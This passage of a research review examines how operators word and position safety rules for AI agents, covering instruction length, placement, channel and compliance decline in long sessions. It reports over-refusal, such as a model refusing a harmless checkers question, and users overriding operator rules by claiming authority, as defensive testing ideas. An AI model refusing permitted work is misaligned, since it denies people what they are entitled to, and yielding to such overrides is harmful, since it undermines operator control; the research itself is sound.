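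The best results, in the bottom row of the table, suggest that over-refusal comes less from having detailed rules than from applying them badly, since the same rule document led to frequent over-refusal before training and very little afterward. This conclusion is less certain because the judge that scored these models came from Qwen3Guard, the same model family that supplied the rewards during their training. The models may have learned both to apply the rules and to produce responses that this judge scores highly. Most operators also can't retrain the model they use, so the untrained results are the relevant ones for them.

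### Instruction files of 25 to 500 lines

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, studied length on a larger scale and with an actual agent. In 1,650 sessions, Claude Code wrote or changed 16,050 functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. The project's instruction file required the agent to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system, and a program checked each function for it. In sessions without the instruction file, the agent did not add the comment to any of 1,669 functions, so any compliance came from the instruction.

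McMillan varied four features of the instructions, mostly one at a time, and ran each combination 50 times across five coding tasks. The compliance rates below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main model.

| Feature varied | Conditions | Compliance rates |
|---|---|---|
| File length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 of 250 | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
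| Number of files | One, two, or two plus two in subfolders | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of the four features had a statistically detectable effect, and neither did the combinations McMillan tested, such as length together with position. Even the contradictory rule, which told the agent to keep function bodies free of the kind of comment the main rule required, had no detectable effect. The extra lines in the longer files covered topics common in real instruction files, so the lack of a detectable length effect is also some evidence against instruction dilution, at least up to 500 lines.

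Failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect. McMillan therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{the feature has an effect})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{the feature has no effect})}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the results fit both hypotheses equally well. For file length the value was 0.096, so the results were about ten times as probable if length had no effect. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the chance of an effect at about 9%. For the contradictory rule the value was 0.053, so the results were about 19 times as probable if the rule had no effect.

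A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect is assumed by the hypothesis that length matters. McMillan tried four assumptions, and all of them favored no length effect, by odds ranging from about 5 to 1 to about 50 to 1. But a hypothesis that allows for large effects fits poorly when the true effect is tiny, so these figures don't rule out a change of two or three points. The calculation also tested for a steady rise or fall with length, so it provides weaker evidence about the pattern in the table, where compliance peaked at 250 lines, although that pattern could easily be chance.

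The results for position and number of files have no such support. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than near the top, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points either way, so a true drop of nearly 12 points would also fit the data. The same applies to the 6-point drop with files in subfolders. McMillan's claim that the data rule out effects of more than about 6 points for these two features therefore seems too strong. Operators should treat both questions as open.

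The agent's task affected compliance more than the file did. Compliance was 71% when the agent built an analytics page and 45% when it reorganized an existing sidebar, but the two tasks differed in too many ways to show why. Compliance also tended to fall as a session produced more code, with the odds of compliance dropping by an average of 5.6% for each additional function. At a constant rate, ten more functions would reduce compliance from 70% to about 57%, but the decline wasn't constant, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

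The study has three main limits for someone writing safety text. First, the rule was trivial and applied to every function, whereas most safety rules are conditional. Second, the files were no longer than 500 lines, and each session had a single request and no follow-up messages, so the results don't cover very large policies or long sessions. Third, McMillan kept the rule's wording fixed, so the study can't show whether a longer and more precise version would have worked better. Even in the best condition, the agent left out the comment about a third of the time, which a shorter file would not have fixed.

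### What extra instructions cost the task

Longer instructions could also make an agent slower or worse at its job. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this for project instruction files with four pairings of coding agent and model. The agents worked on 300 tasks from well-known software projects and 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Each agent tried every task without a file and with a model-generated file, and also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' file. An agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests.

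The files made no statistically significant difference to the agents' success rate. Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the first set of tasks and 2 points on the second, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Generated files also increased the average cost by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and the developers' files by up to 19%. With a file, the agents took an average of two to four extra steps per task, running more tests and reading more of the code.

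The extra cost seems to come from what the instructions ask for, not from their length. The developers' files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words, and Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between length and either cost or success. When they removed only the section on testing from the generated files, cost fell by 21% on one set of tasks and 16% on the other, with no significant change in success. Agents followed the instructions closely, using a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't.

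*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports similar success rates from a smaller experiment. Claude Code and Codex attempted up to 17 tasks from three projects with no instruction file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with reference pages to consult when needed. In that order, Claude Code's success rates were 53%, 56% and 56%, and Codex's were 59%, 57% and 53%. By Khatri's calculation, the experiment was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point difference 43% of the time. Khatri also looked at tasks that the agents almost completed and concluded that the agents had failed for lack of programming skill, which an instruction file can't supply.

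In one of Khatri's projects, instructions seem to have saved work. The file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes to run. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per task. With the file in its prompt, it ran the set 2.4 times and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri found this pattern afterward in five tasks, so it's only suggestive. But it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding, because in both cases the amount of work depended on what the agent was told to do.

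The same reasoning applies to safety text, although neither study tested safety rules. A rule that requires the office assistant to check an approval list before every email adds a step to every email, however briefly the operator words it. A long definition of "customer record" adds no steps, only more text for the model to read. Suppose the full policy is 2,000 words, or about 2,700 tokens, and the assistant calls the model 100 times a day with an average context of 60,000 tokens. The model then reads 6 million tokens a day, and the policy accounts for 4.5% of them. This expense is real but small compared with the cost of a leak.

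### Choosing between detail and brevity

The argument for detail is that a short rule leaves the agent to settle the unclear cases. "Never send customer records outside the company" leaves unclear whether the total owed by all overdue customers counts as a record, and whether a contractor with a company email address counts as outside. If the agent guesses wrong, it can send something it shouldn't or refuse ordinary work. A few more sentences could settle both questions.

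These studies don't directly support that argument, because none of them compares a vague rule with a precise version of the same rule. Wang and colleagues come closest, and in their experiment more detail increased both safety and over-refusal. But their long prompt was mostly a list of forbidden topics, which gave the models more reasons to refuse without defining the limits of each prohibition. In one of their examples, the model trained on written safety policies refused to answer "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" because it decided that the question might fall under harassment. A sentence excluding games from the policy might have prevented that refusal, but a longer list of topics wouldn't have.

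More detail also creates more opportunities for mistakes. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules from coding agents' instruction files about which parts of a program may depend on which others. The code already violated 33 of the rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all of those violations remained. An agent working on such a project has instructions that contradict the code. A detailed safety policy can also be inaccurate, for instance by naming an approver who has left the company.

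Some details can weaken a rule even when they are true. When Okamoto and colleagues tested a purchasing assistant, mentioning a small, unlikely fine had this effect. A full legal policy probably contains many such details, such as penalties, background and the reasons for exceptions, and pasting in the whole document would give the agent all of them.

The argument for brevity also has gaps. McMillan's results give no reason to cut an instruction file of a few hundred lines just to make it shorter. The losses described in the previous section came from adding rules, and a sentence that explains an existing rule doesn't necessarily add one. The short passages that worked well in *Mind the GAP* still left many violations, and nobody has shown that they were the best length. None of the studies here varied only the length of safety text in a long agent session, for example by comparing a full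 policy with a summary over a day's work. We therefore don't know how much detail an agent can use in such a session.

Until someone runs that comparison, it makes sense to start with a short rule and add only the sentences that settle a case the agent is likely to meet. For the office assistant, the text might read: "Never send customer records outside the company. A record is anything that identifies a customer, including names, balances and contact details. Totals that identify nobody are fine. Staff at contractors count as outside, even if they have a company email address. If a request would break this rule, say so and offer to ask the account manager." This text is under 60 words, and an operator can test each sentence separately. To test the sentence about totals, the operator can ask the assistant to send an auditor the total owed by all customers, once with that sentence in the prompt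 and once without it. If the assistant sends the total both times, the sentence isn't needed.

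## Deciding where in the context to put the rules

After settling the wording, an operator has to choose a position and a channel for each rule. Position means where the rule comes in a list and how much text separates it from the point where the agent needs it. The channel is how the rule reaches the agent, such as through the system prompt, the user's message, a memory file or a document that the agent opens with a tool. The best-known evidence on position is a 2023 experiment in which language models often missed facts in the middle of a long input. Recent models do this less, and experiments that test rules instead of facts don't consistently find the same effect. The channel probably matters more for a safety rule, because it affects whether a later request can override the rule.

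### The lost-in-the-middle experiment

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. For each question, a model received 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search system chose the others for their relevance to the question. Liu and colleagues varied the answer passage's position in the list. A model that used all parts of its input equally well would have scored the same at every position.

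Models answered questions most accurately when the passage containing the answer was at the very beginning or end of the input, and least accurately when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points. It answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the answer passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below 56.1%, so it did worse with the answer in its input than with no passages at all. Versions of the same models with larger context windows did no better on inputs that fit both versions.

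Even then, some models did not have this weakness on simpler tasks. In a second experiment, models had to return the value paired with a random key in a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. Stating the key both before and after the list made performance nearly perfect, probably because a model processes text from left to right and can look for a match only if it has already read the key. A rule in the system prompt should have a similar advantage, because the model processes the rest of the session after reading it. But putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages hardly helped.

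### What remains of the effect in recent models

Later tests found less of a U shape and more of an advantage for text near the end. With inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the models in *HELMET* (2024) generally did best with facts near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the beginning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also reports that large models usually do better with text at the end than at the beginning, although it found one case of the opposite. This advantage would make system prompts less effective, because they come first.

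Models now have less trouble with simple lookups in the middle of a long context. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one model, Hunyuan-A13B, through extra training on long texts. On inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model initially had the most trouble with facts 30% to 80% of the way through, but the training substantially reduced it. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about facts placed 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through a fictional reference work. With up to 64,000 tokens of text, the models recalled at least 98% of the facts, so recall could not have been much worse in the middle.

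On harder tasks, position can still affect accuracy. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on math word problems placed at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text, with 50 problems per condition. When the other text consisted of solved math problems, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy at 64,000 tokens was 96% with the target problem at the end and 8% with it in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 100% at the end and 68% in the middle. Three other recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) differed by no more than 4 points between the two positions. But when the surrounding problems were given without solutions, all four recent models did worse in the middle at every length, by 16 to 56 points.

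The surrounding text seems to matter at least as much as the position. Three of five older models showed almost no difference between the middle and the end when the other text was Wikipedia and news articles, even at 64,000 tokens. Across the same five models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end, so the models were often solving the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that distraction by competing questions may explain the drops with unsolved problems. If the same applies to rules, which is an extrapolation from math problems, a spending limit in the middle of a policy that lists ten other spending limits is at greater risk than one surrounded by spreadsheets.

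### Why the ends have an advantage

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, traced the effect to attention. In Vicuna-7B, passages at the beginning and end of a list of 20 received more attention than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled the list. They modeled the attention that a passage $x$ receives at position $k$ as

$$\text{attention}(x, k) = \text{relevance}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}.$$

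Researchers estimated the models' bias toward the ends of the context by putting the same dummy passage at each position and recording the attention it received. Subtracting that amount from a real passage's attention leaves an estimate of the passage's relevance. When the passage containing the answer was in the middle of 20, ranking by raw attention put it in the top three only 21% of the time, compared with 68% for corrected attention. Correcting the attention while the model wrote its answers improved accuracy by up to 15 points. The models had therefore often detected that the middle passage was relevant, but the bias outweighed it.

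Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* that attention weights are an imperfect guide to what influences a model's output. They instead estimated how much each earlier word contributed to the next-word prediction in four older models. Recent words had by far the most influence, and this influence grew in later layers. The first words had only a slight advantage. Scrambling the words hardly changed the pattern, which suggests that it comes from the model rather than the text. However, most of their measurements used stretches of only ten words. Hsieh and colleagues' result is also more than a correlation, because answers improved when they changed the attention.

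Training could cause the bias toward the beginning and end of the context. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to reproduce the whole list tended to start from its beginning. Models that had to reproduce only the last one to seven items did better on the most recent ones. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. A larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, recalled nearly everything but started from either the beginning or the end.

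The advantage for recent items follows directly from a task that requires recalling them. The advantage for early items is harder to explain, because the whole-list task rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues found this early advantage in another type of model that processes text from left to right, but not in T5, which reads the whole input in both directions. It also disappeared when they disrupted attention sinks, the first few tokens of a text, which receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. If position effects depend on the training tasks and the model's design, they should differ between models and change with new training methods.

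### Finding a fact and following a rule

McMillan detected no U shape in compliance across five positions in a coding agent's instruction file. McMillan's tentative explanation is that a question about a passage gives the model a cue for what to look for, while a rule that applies to every output, such as beginning each reply with a status line, does not.

The same reasoning gives a different prediction for conditional safety rules. A request to email a list of overdue accounts to a debt collector resembles the text of a rule against sending customer records outside the company. The request can act as a cue for the rule, as a question does for a fact, so whether an agent follows the rule may also depend on the rule's position. In that case, tests with formatting rules would miss a position effect that matters for safety.

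Position may also affect whether the assistant uses the facts that a rule depends on. The office assistant's rule says that contractors count as outsiders. Suppose an email it read at ten in the morning mentioned that a colleague is a contractor. By late afternoon, that email is in the middle of the context. The assistant could overlook it and send that colleague the records while still trying to follow the rule. Having the assistant look up each recipient before sending would prevent this mistake, but moving the rule wouldn't.

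There is little direct evidence on safety. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments and placed them in different parts of a long input. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's safety score varied little between fragments placed at the beginning, middle and end. This experiment moved the harmful content and relied on the model's built-in norms, so it can't show where to put a company's own rule.

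### The order of rules in a list

Several experiments have varied the order of rules, but the rules were all about writing and format, not safety. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave five open models 538 requests, each with up to ten rules in random order. They found no consistent relationship between a rule's position and how often the models followed it, and the models generally followed middle rules at least as often as the first or last. But ten short rules take up very little text, so this result doesn't show whether models would follow rules in the middle of a long session equally well.

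Whether early or late rules in a longer list are followed more often depends on the model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write emails, reviews and memos about products while following up to 20 rules. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early rules more often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral followed later ones more often.

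The way Purpura and colleagues averaged their results makes the advantage for early rules less certain. Only the longest lists have an eighteenth rule, but the average for early positions also includes many short lists. Nearly all the models complied less when a list had more than 15 rules, so even a model unaffected by the order of the rules would appear to comply more with early ones. This bias makes an advantage for later rules harder to detect, so the results showing one for Claude, Gemini and Mixtral are more convincing.

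The position a model favors can also depend on the task. Kutomanov describes an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues in which models had to include a list of required words. GPT-4 favored early words and Llama 3 8B favored late ones. In Purpura and colleagues' test, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B favored early rules. An operator who knows that a model favors early items in one kind of list can't assume it will favor them in another.

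Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, looked at difficulty instead of position alone. They ranked rules by how often models failed them and arranged seven rules in 12 different orders. To describe an order, they compared every pair of rules in it with a list that runs from hardest to easiest:

$$\text{order score} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

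A score of 1 means the hardest rules come first, and −1 means the easiest come first. Most of the six models did better with the hardest rules first. For Llama 3 8B, the per-rule compliance rate was 53% with the easiest first and 61% with the hardest first. Its compliance rose from 28% to 67% for rules about which language to write in and from 23% to 53% for punctuation rules, but fell from 81% to 75% for content rules.

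One plausible explanation is that the model favored early rules and that an early position helped most with hard rules. This can't explain everything, because compliance with format and keyword rules also improved, even though they were among the easier rules and so mostly moved later. The improvement was larger, up to about 25 points, when users gave the rules one at a time over several turns. But the model then revised its text after every rule, so the order also affected the drafts it worked from. All the models in this study were small or are now old, and putting the hardest rules first is at most something to try.

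### The same rules in the system prompt and the user message

Eliav's other experiment compared putting rules in the system prompt with putting them in the user's message, ahead of the request. Models had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, and a program checked every rule. Five rules appeared in every set: a word count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The rules came as a Markdown list, plain text, prose or a table. With 20 trials for each combination, the experiment had 960 trials per model and 4,800 in total.

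The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule, averaged over formats and placements. The last column shows how the per-rule compliance rate changed when the rules were in the user message instead of the system prompt.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Change with 160 rules in the user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | None detected |
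| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | −8.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | +5.1 points |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | −1.8 points |

No format or placement prevented the collapse in the joint rate at 80 rules. With that many rules, the joint rate can fall this far even when a model usually follows each one, so the collapse does not mean that the models ignored the rules.

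Placement helped two models and hurt two others, so neither channel was better overall. The 1.8-point difference for Qwen 27B could easily be noise. With 160 rules there were only 80 essays per placement, so margins of error narrow enough to detect such a small difference must have been calculated by treating each rule check as a separate observation. But checks on the same essay are not fully independent. With 160 checks per essay, even the weak correlation of 0.07 that Vasileva found between failures in another experiment would make the margins about three and a half times as wide. The three larger differences would probably still exceed these wider margins.

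Format mattered less for most models. At 160 rules, Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text than with Markdown. Format had a larger effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose per-rule rate at 80 rules was 10.7 points lower with prose and 15 points lower with a table than with plain text. In many of these failures, Gemini produced no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its own checking of the rules. If this happened more often when the rules were in the user message, it would also explain some of the effect of placement on Gemini.

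In both placements, the rules came almost immediately before the essay request, so the experiment changed the channel but not the distance between the rules and the request. The operator and the user also never disagreed, so the experiment can't show which channel a model would obey if they did.

### Authority and the choice of channel

Such disagreements are the main concern for a safety rule. The office assistant is most likely to break the records rule when an employee asks it to. A rule in the system prompt comes from the operator, and the employee has no authority to change it. But if an employee pasted the rule into the chat that morning, the assistant could reasonably treat a new request from the same employee as a change of mind.

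Models don't give the system prompt this priority automatically. The system prompt is text with a marker that identifies its source, and attention processes it like any other text, so developers have to train the model to use the marker. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reviews the research on this problem. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks the system prompt first, the user's messages second and the results of tool calls third. They found that without explicit training, models treated instructions from all three sources alike. In a 2025 benchmark called IHEval, the best open model handled only 48% of conflicting instructions correctly. The review also describes evidence that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced models more than whether an instruction came from the system or the user.

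These results show that an operator can't assume the system prompt will take priority over a user's request, though they are too old to show how often today's best models let a user override it. An operator can test this by putting the rule in the system prompt, having a user ask for something that breaks it, and seeing what the agent does. It also helps to try having the user claim to be a manager, or claim that everyone on the team has agreed to the exception.

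Tool results are the weakest place to put a rule because the instruction hierarchy ranks them last. Otherwise, an outsider who can edit a web page or send an email could give the agent orders. A company policy that the agent opens as a file is also a tool result, so if the operator wants the agent to obey it, the system prompt should name the file and state that its rules are binding. Essential rules should be in the system prompt itself, which usually survives when the harness summarizes the session.

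A memory file's reliability depends on who writes it. The harness can load an operator's file unchanged, but a file the agent writes for itself can lose information. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), GPT-5.5 kept written notes about users as their histories grew. The notes retained 63% of the relevant concepts when limited to 2,048 tokens, 83% at 4,096 and 91% at 8,192, and information from the middle was still retained least. The notes held facts about users, not safety rules, but the result is a reason not to rely on an agent to copy its own restrictions into memory.

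### Placing a rule within the system prompt

The evidence doesn't support a single best position within the system prompt. The advice to put critical rules first or last is backed by good evidence that older models find facts better in those positions, but the evidence that models follow rules better there is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues' results on math problems give some indirect support for keeping a rule away from similar text that could be confused with it.

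Exceptions may deserve more care than other rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions began with an emphatic order to read a reference file. In four test cases the agent ran out of time because it had no tools for opening files. Adding an exception below the order fixed two cases. Rewriting the exception to rule out retries and moving it above the order fixed all four. The paper attributes this to the agent acting on the order before it reached the exception. That is doubtful if both were already in the context, because a model processes the whole context before it produces any output. The example can't show whether the new position or the new wording helped, because both changed together and there were so few cases. An operator can avoid the problem by writing the exception into the rule itself, as in "Read the reference file if you have file tools."

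The operator can also state which instructions take priority. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes several versions of this statement. The vague ones only tell the model to respect the instruction hierarchy. More explicit ones specify that users cannot override system instructions, and the most detailed ones add what to do in a conflict, such as refusing the override and continuing with the safe part of the task. According to the paper's title, system prompts change how readily a model refuses more than how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. An operator who adds a priority statement should therefore check that the agent still carries out permitted requests.

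For the office assistant, this means putting the records rule in the system prompt, with its definition and exceptions next to it, and stating that employees cannot waive it. The company should test whether the rule works better as the first or the last rule, using its own model and a realistic amount of session text before the forbidden request. It would need about 430 trials for each position to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% compliance.

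## Checking whether rules lose force as a session grows

Many models follow some system prompt rules less often late in a long session, even though the rules normally stay in the context throughout. The usual explanation is instruction dilution, but the evidence that dilution causes the decline is weak. Models also copy their own earlier outputs, including their mistakes, and copying explains several results that dilution does not. Almost all the rules in the experiments concern format, style or language, and none of the main experiments tested a safety rule.

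### The dilution argument

The argument has three steps:

1. As a session grows, a rule makes up a smaller share of the tokens in the context.
2. The attention that the model gives the rule falls with that share.
3. The model obeys the rule less often as it gives the rule less attention.

The claim about token share is arithmetic. In the office assistant's session, for example, the records rule fell from 1.2% to 0.1% of the context. The claims about attention and obedience concern how models behave, and either could be false. *StateGate* (2026), which proposes a way of writing constraints for long-running agents, assumes them, starting from the premise that the chance of an agent acting on a statement tends to zero as the context grows without limit. Its conclusion that natural-language rules are fragile in long contexts depends on that premise, so it isn't evidence for dilution.

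### From token share to attention

If a model spread its attention evenly, a rule of $r$ tokens in a context of $n$ tokens would get a share of $r/n$. But models learn to score some tokens higher than others. If the rule's tokens all score $a$ points higher than the rest, the rule's share is

$$\frac{r\,e^{a}}{r\,e^{a} + (n - r)}.$$

An advantage of about 4.5 gives the 150-token records rule half of the attention in the assistant's starting context of 13,000 tokens. At 133,000 tokens, the rule gets half of the attention with an advantage of 6.8. A fairly small increase in the score can therefore make up for a tenfold increase in the context.

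A long enough context will eventually dilute a rule's share of attention. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) proves that in standard models, the share going to a rule of $r$ tokens in a context of $n$ tokens can never exceed $r\,e^{\Delta}/n$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the median gap after training was 17 to 18 in the early layers and larger in the deep ones. With a gap of 17, the limit for a 150-token rule drops below 100% only when the context exceeds 3.6 billion tokens, so the theorem doesn't restrict any real session.

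*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much attention one part of LLaMA2-7B gave to its system prompt in 12 conversations. The prompt's share of attention stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, even though every new token reduced the prompt's share of the text. It dropped sharply between replies, after the other speaker's message. If attention had been spread evenly across the text, the prompt's share would have declined smoothly no matter who was writing. Li and colleagues propose that the model's own words stay close to the prompt that shaped them, while another speaker's words may not. If that is right, tool results would draw more attention away from an agent's system prompt than the agent's own reasoning would, but the study didn't include agents.

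Xiang's measurements fit dilution better. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention to the prompt fell roughly in line with its token share over 2,048 tokens, with swings of about 30% either way. Xiang also gave small models pairs of different prompts followed by identical text and measured how long the difference in the model's internal state lasted. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt and $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7. At that rate, 20% to 28% of the difference remains after ten times as much text.

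The later text in that experiment was encyclopedia prose unrelated to either prompt, so the model did not need to use the prompt at that point. Similarly, the office assistant needs the records rule when an employee asks it to send records outside the company, not while it reads a calendar. The experiment included no situation comparable to that request.

### From attention to compliance

Both studies also artificially increased the model's attention to a prompt and checked whether the model followed it better. Li and colleagues replaced the system prompt's share of attention, $\pi$, with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. LLaMA2-chat-70B then followed instructions such as replying in French more consistently, but its score on a general knowledge test fell as the adjustment grew stronger. In Xiang's study, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had to answer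 only in French for 2,048 tokens. Extra attention raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. With a similar adjustment, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct often started writing about the instruction.

These results are good evidence that more attention can improve compliance, at least in older or small models. They don't show that a loss of attention caused the original decline, because extra attention might help with any weakly followed instruction. Xiang compared a boost that grew with the context, to offset dilution, with a constant boost of the same average strength. The model stayed in French throughout 78% of eight-turn conversations with no boost, 84% and 91% with two strengths of the growing boost, and 84% and 88% with the matching constant boosts. If dilution were the main problem, the growing boost should have a clear advantage, but with only 32 conversations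 per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage.

Dilution doesn't predict one feature of the decline that Li and colleagues set out to explain. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. As one copy stopped following its own prompt, it gradually began to follow the other's, which it had never seen. If it were only losing track of its instructions, it should have returned to its default behavior. Instead, it seems to have picked up the other copy's style from the conversation.

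*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) comes closer to testing a safety rule, because it includes a task with an instruction to keep private information secret. Across the study, GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions word for word in 61% of cases and came close in most of the others, so forgetting can't explain most of its failures to follow them. The study also mapped a model's attention during the privacy task. Attention went mainly to the latest request, and the model revealed too much. But that request encouraged a detailed answer, which could also explain the disclosure, so the map can't show whether low attention to the privacy instruction caused it.

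### A debugging session of up to 25 turns

Gamage's experiment has the most detailed data on whether agents follow rules less as a session goes on. It included 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers. In each trial, an agent investigated a simulated connection failure in a web application. At turn 2 (a turn is one user message and the agent's response), the user told the agent to read a policy file with eight rules. After a few specific requests, the user kept asking it to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked that summary against all eight rules. Most combinations of model, turn and set of tools had 30 trials.

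Three rules required the agent to begin with a status line, end with an audit marker and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". In one version of the session, the agent had only its three basic tools. Another version added the 20 cloud-tool descriptions mentioned earlier. These were present for up to nine turns, including the final test turn. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were also tested on the version with neutral descriptions.

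In the main result, Mistral Large 3 without the added tools went from 73% compliance with the ban on bullet points at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. The abstract presents this as a fall in compliance with prohibitions generally, but the figures are for one prohibition. The table gives Mistral's rates for all five and the averages for both kinds of rule.

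| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Average of the five prohibitions | 95% | 80% | 71% |
| Average of the three requirements | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Most of the decline comes from the rules against bullet points and code blocks, which are natural in a technical summary. Compliance with the other prohibitions stayed at 87% or above, but no trial left out the policy, so this doesn't show that those rules kept their force. A model that rarely writes "however" in incident reports would score close to 100% with or without a rule against it. Later summaries may also have been longer, giving the model more chances to use a bullet point, and the program didn't adjust for length.

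Only three other models have results for individual rules. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25 without the added tools, while its compliance with every other prohibition stayed at or above 90%. Nemotron 120B's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 77% to 43% by turn 10, then rose to 63% by turn 25. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in 178 trials without the added tools and only two in 185 trials with them.

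Compliance often declined over the session, but not for every model. For all 12 models, Gamage reports how often the summary broke at least one rule. Without the added tools, this rate was higher at turn 25 than at turn 5 for seven models, lower for three and unchanged for two. It rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1.

The study may also understate how well rules hold up in a system prompt. Its abstract refers to system-prompt instructions, but the system prompt contained no rules. The agent read them from a file that it opened with a tool, which is the channel with the least authority. The contexts reached only about 35,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of what the office assistant accumulates in a day.

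### Copying earlier outputs

An agent's responses stay in its context, and language models tend to continue patterns that appear there. If the agent uses bullet points at turn 8, it has an example to copy at turn 9. Gamage acknowledges that this could have inflated the decline and suggests repeating the test with a history in which the agent followed every rule.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a very similar comparison from work on a different problem. A model produced radio messages over 36 turns. With one heavily specified prompt, the quality of its messages fell within the first ten turns and never recovered. After it gave one bare acknowledgment, such as "Roger", it became more likely to give another, and it left out a required handoff to the next controller. When the researchers replaced its earlier messages with the correct ones, quality stayed flat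 for all 36 turns. The conversation grew in both cases, so growth alone can't explain the decline. With lighter prompts, however, replacing the earlier messages made no distinguishable difference, so a model's own mistakes don't always degrade its later messages.

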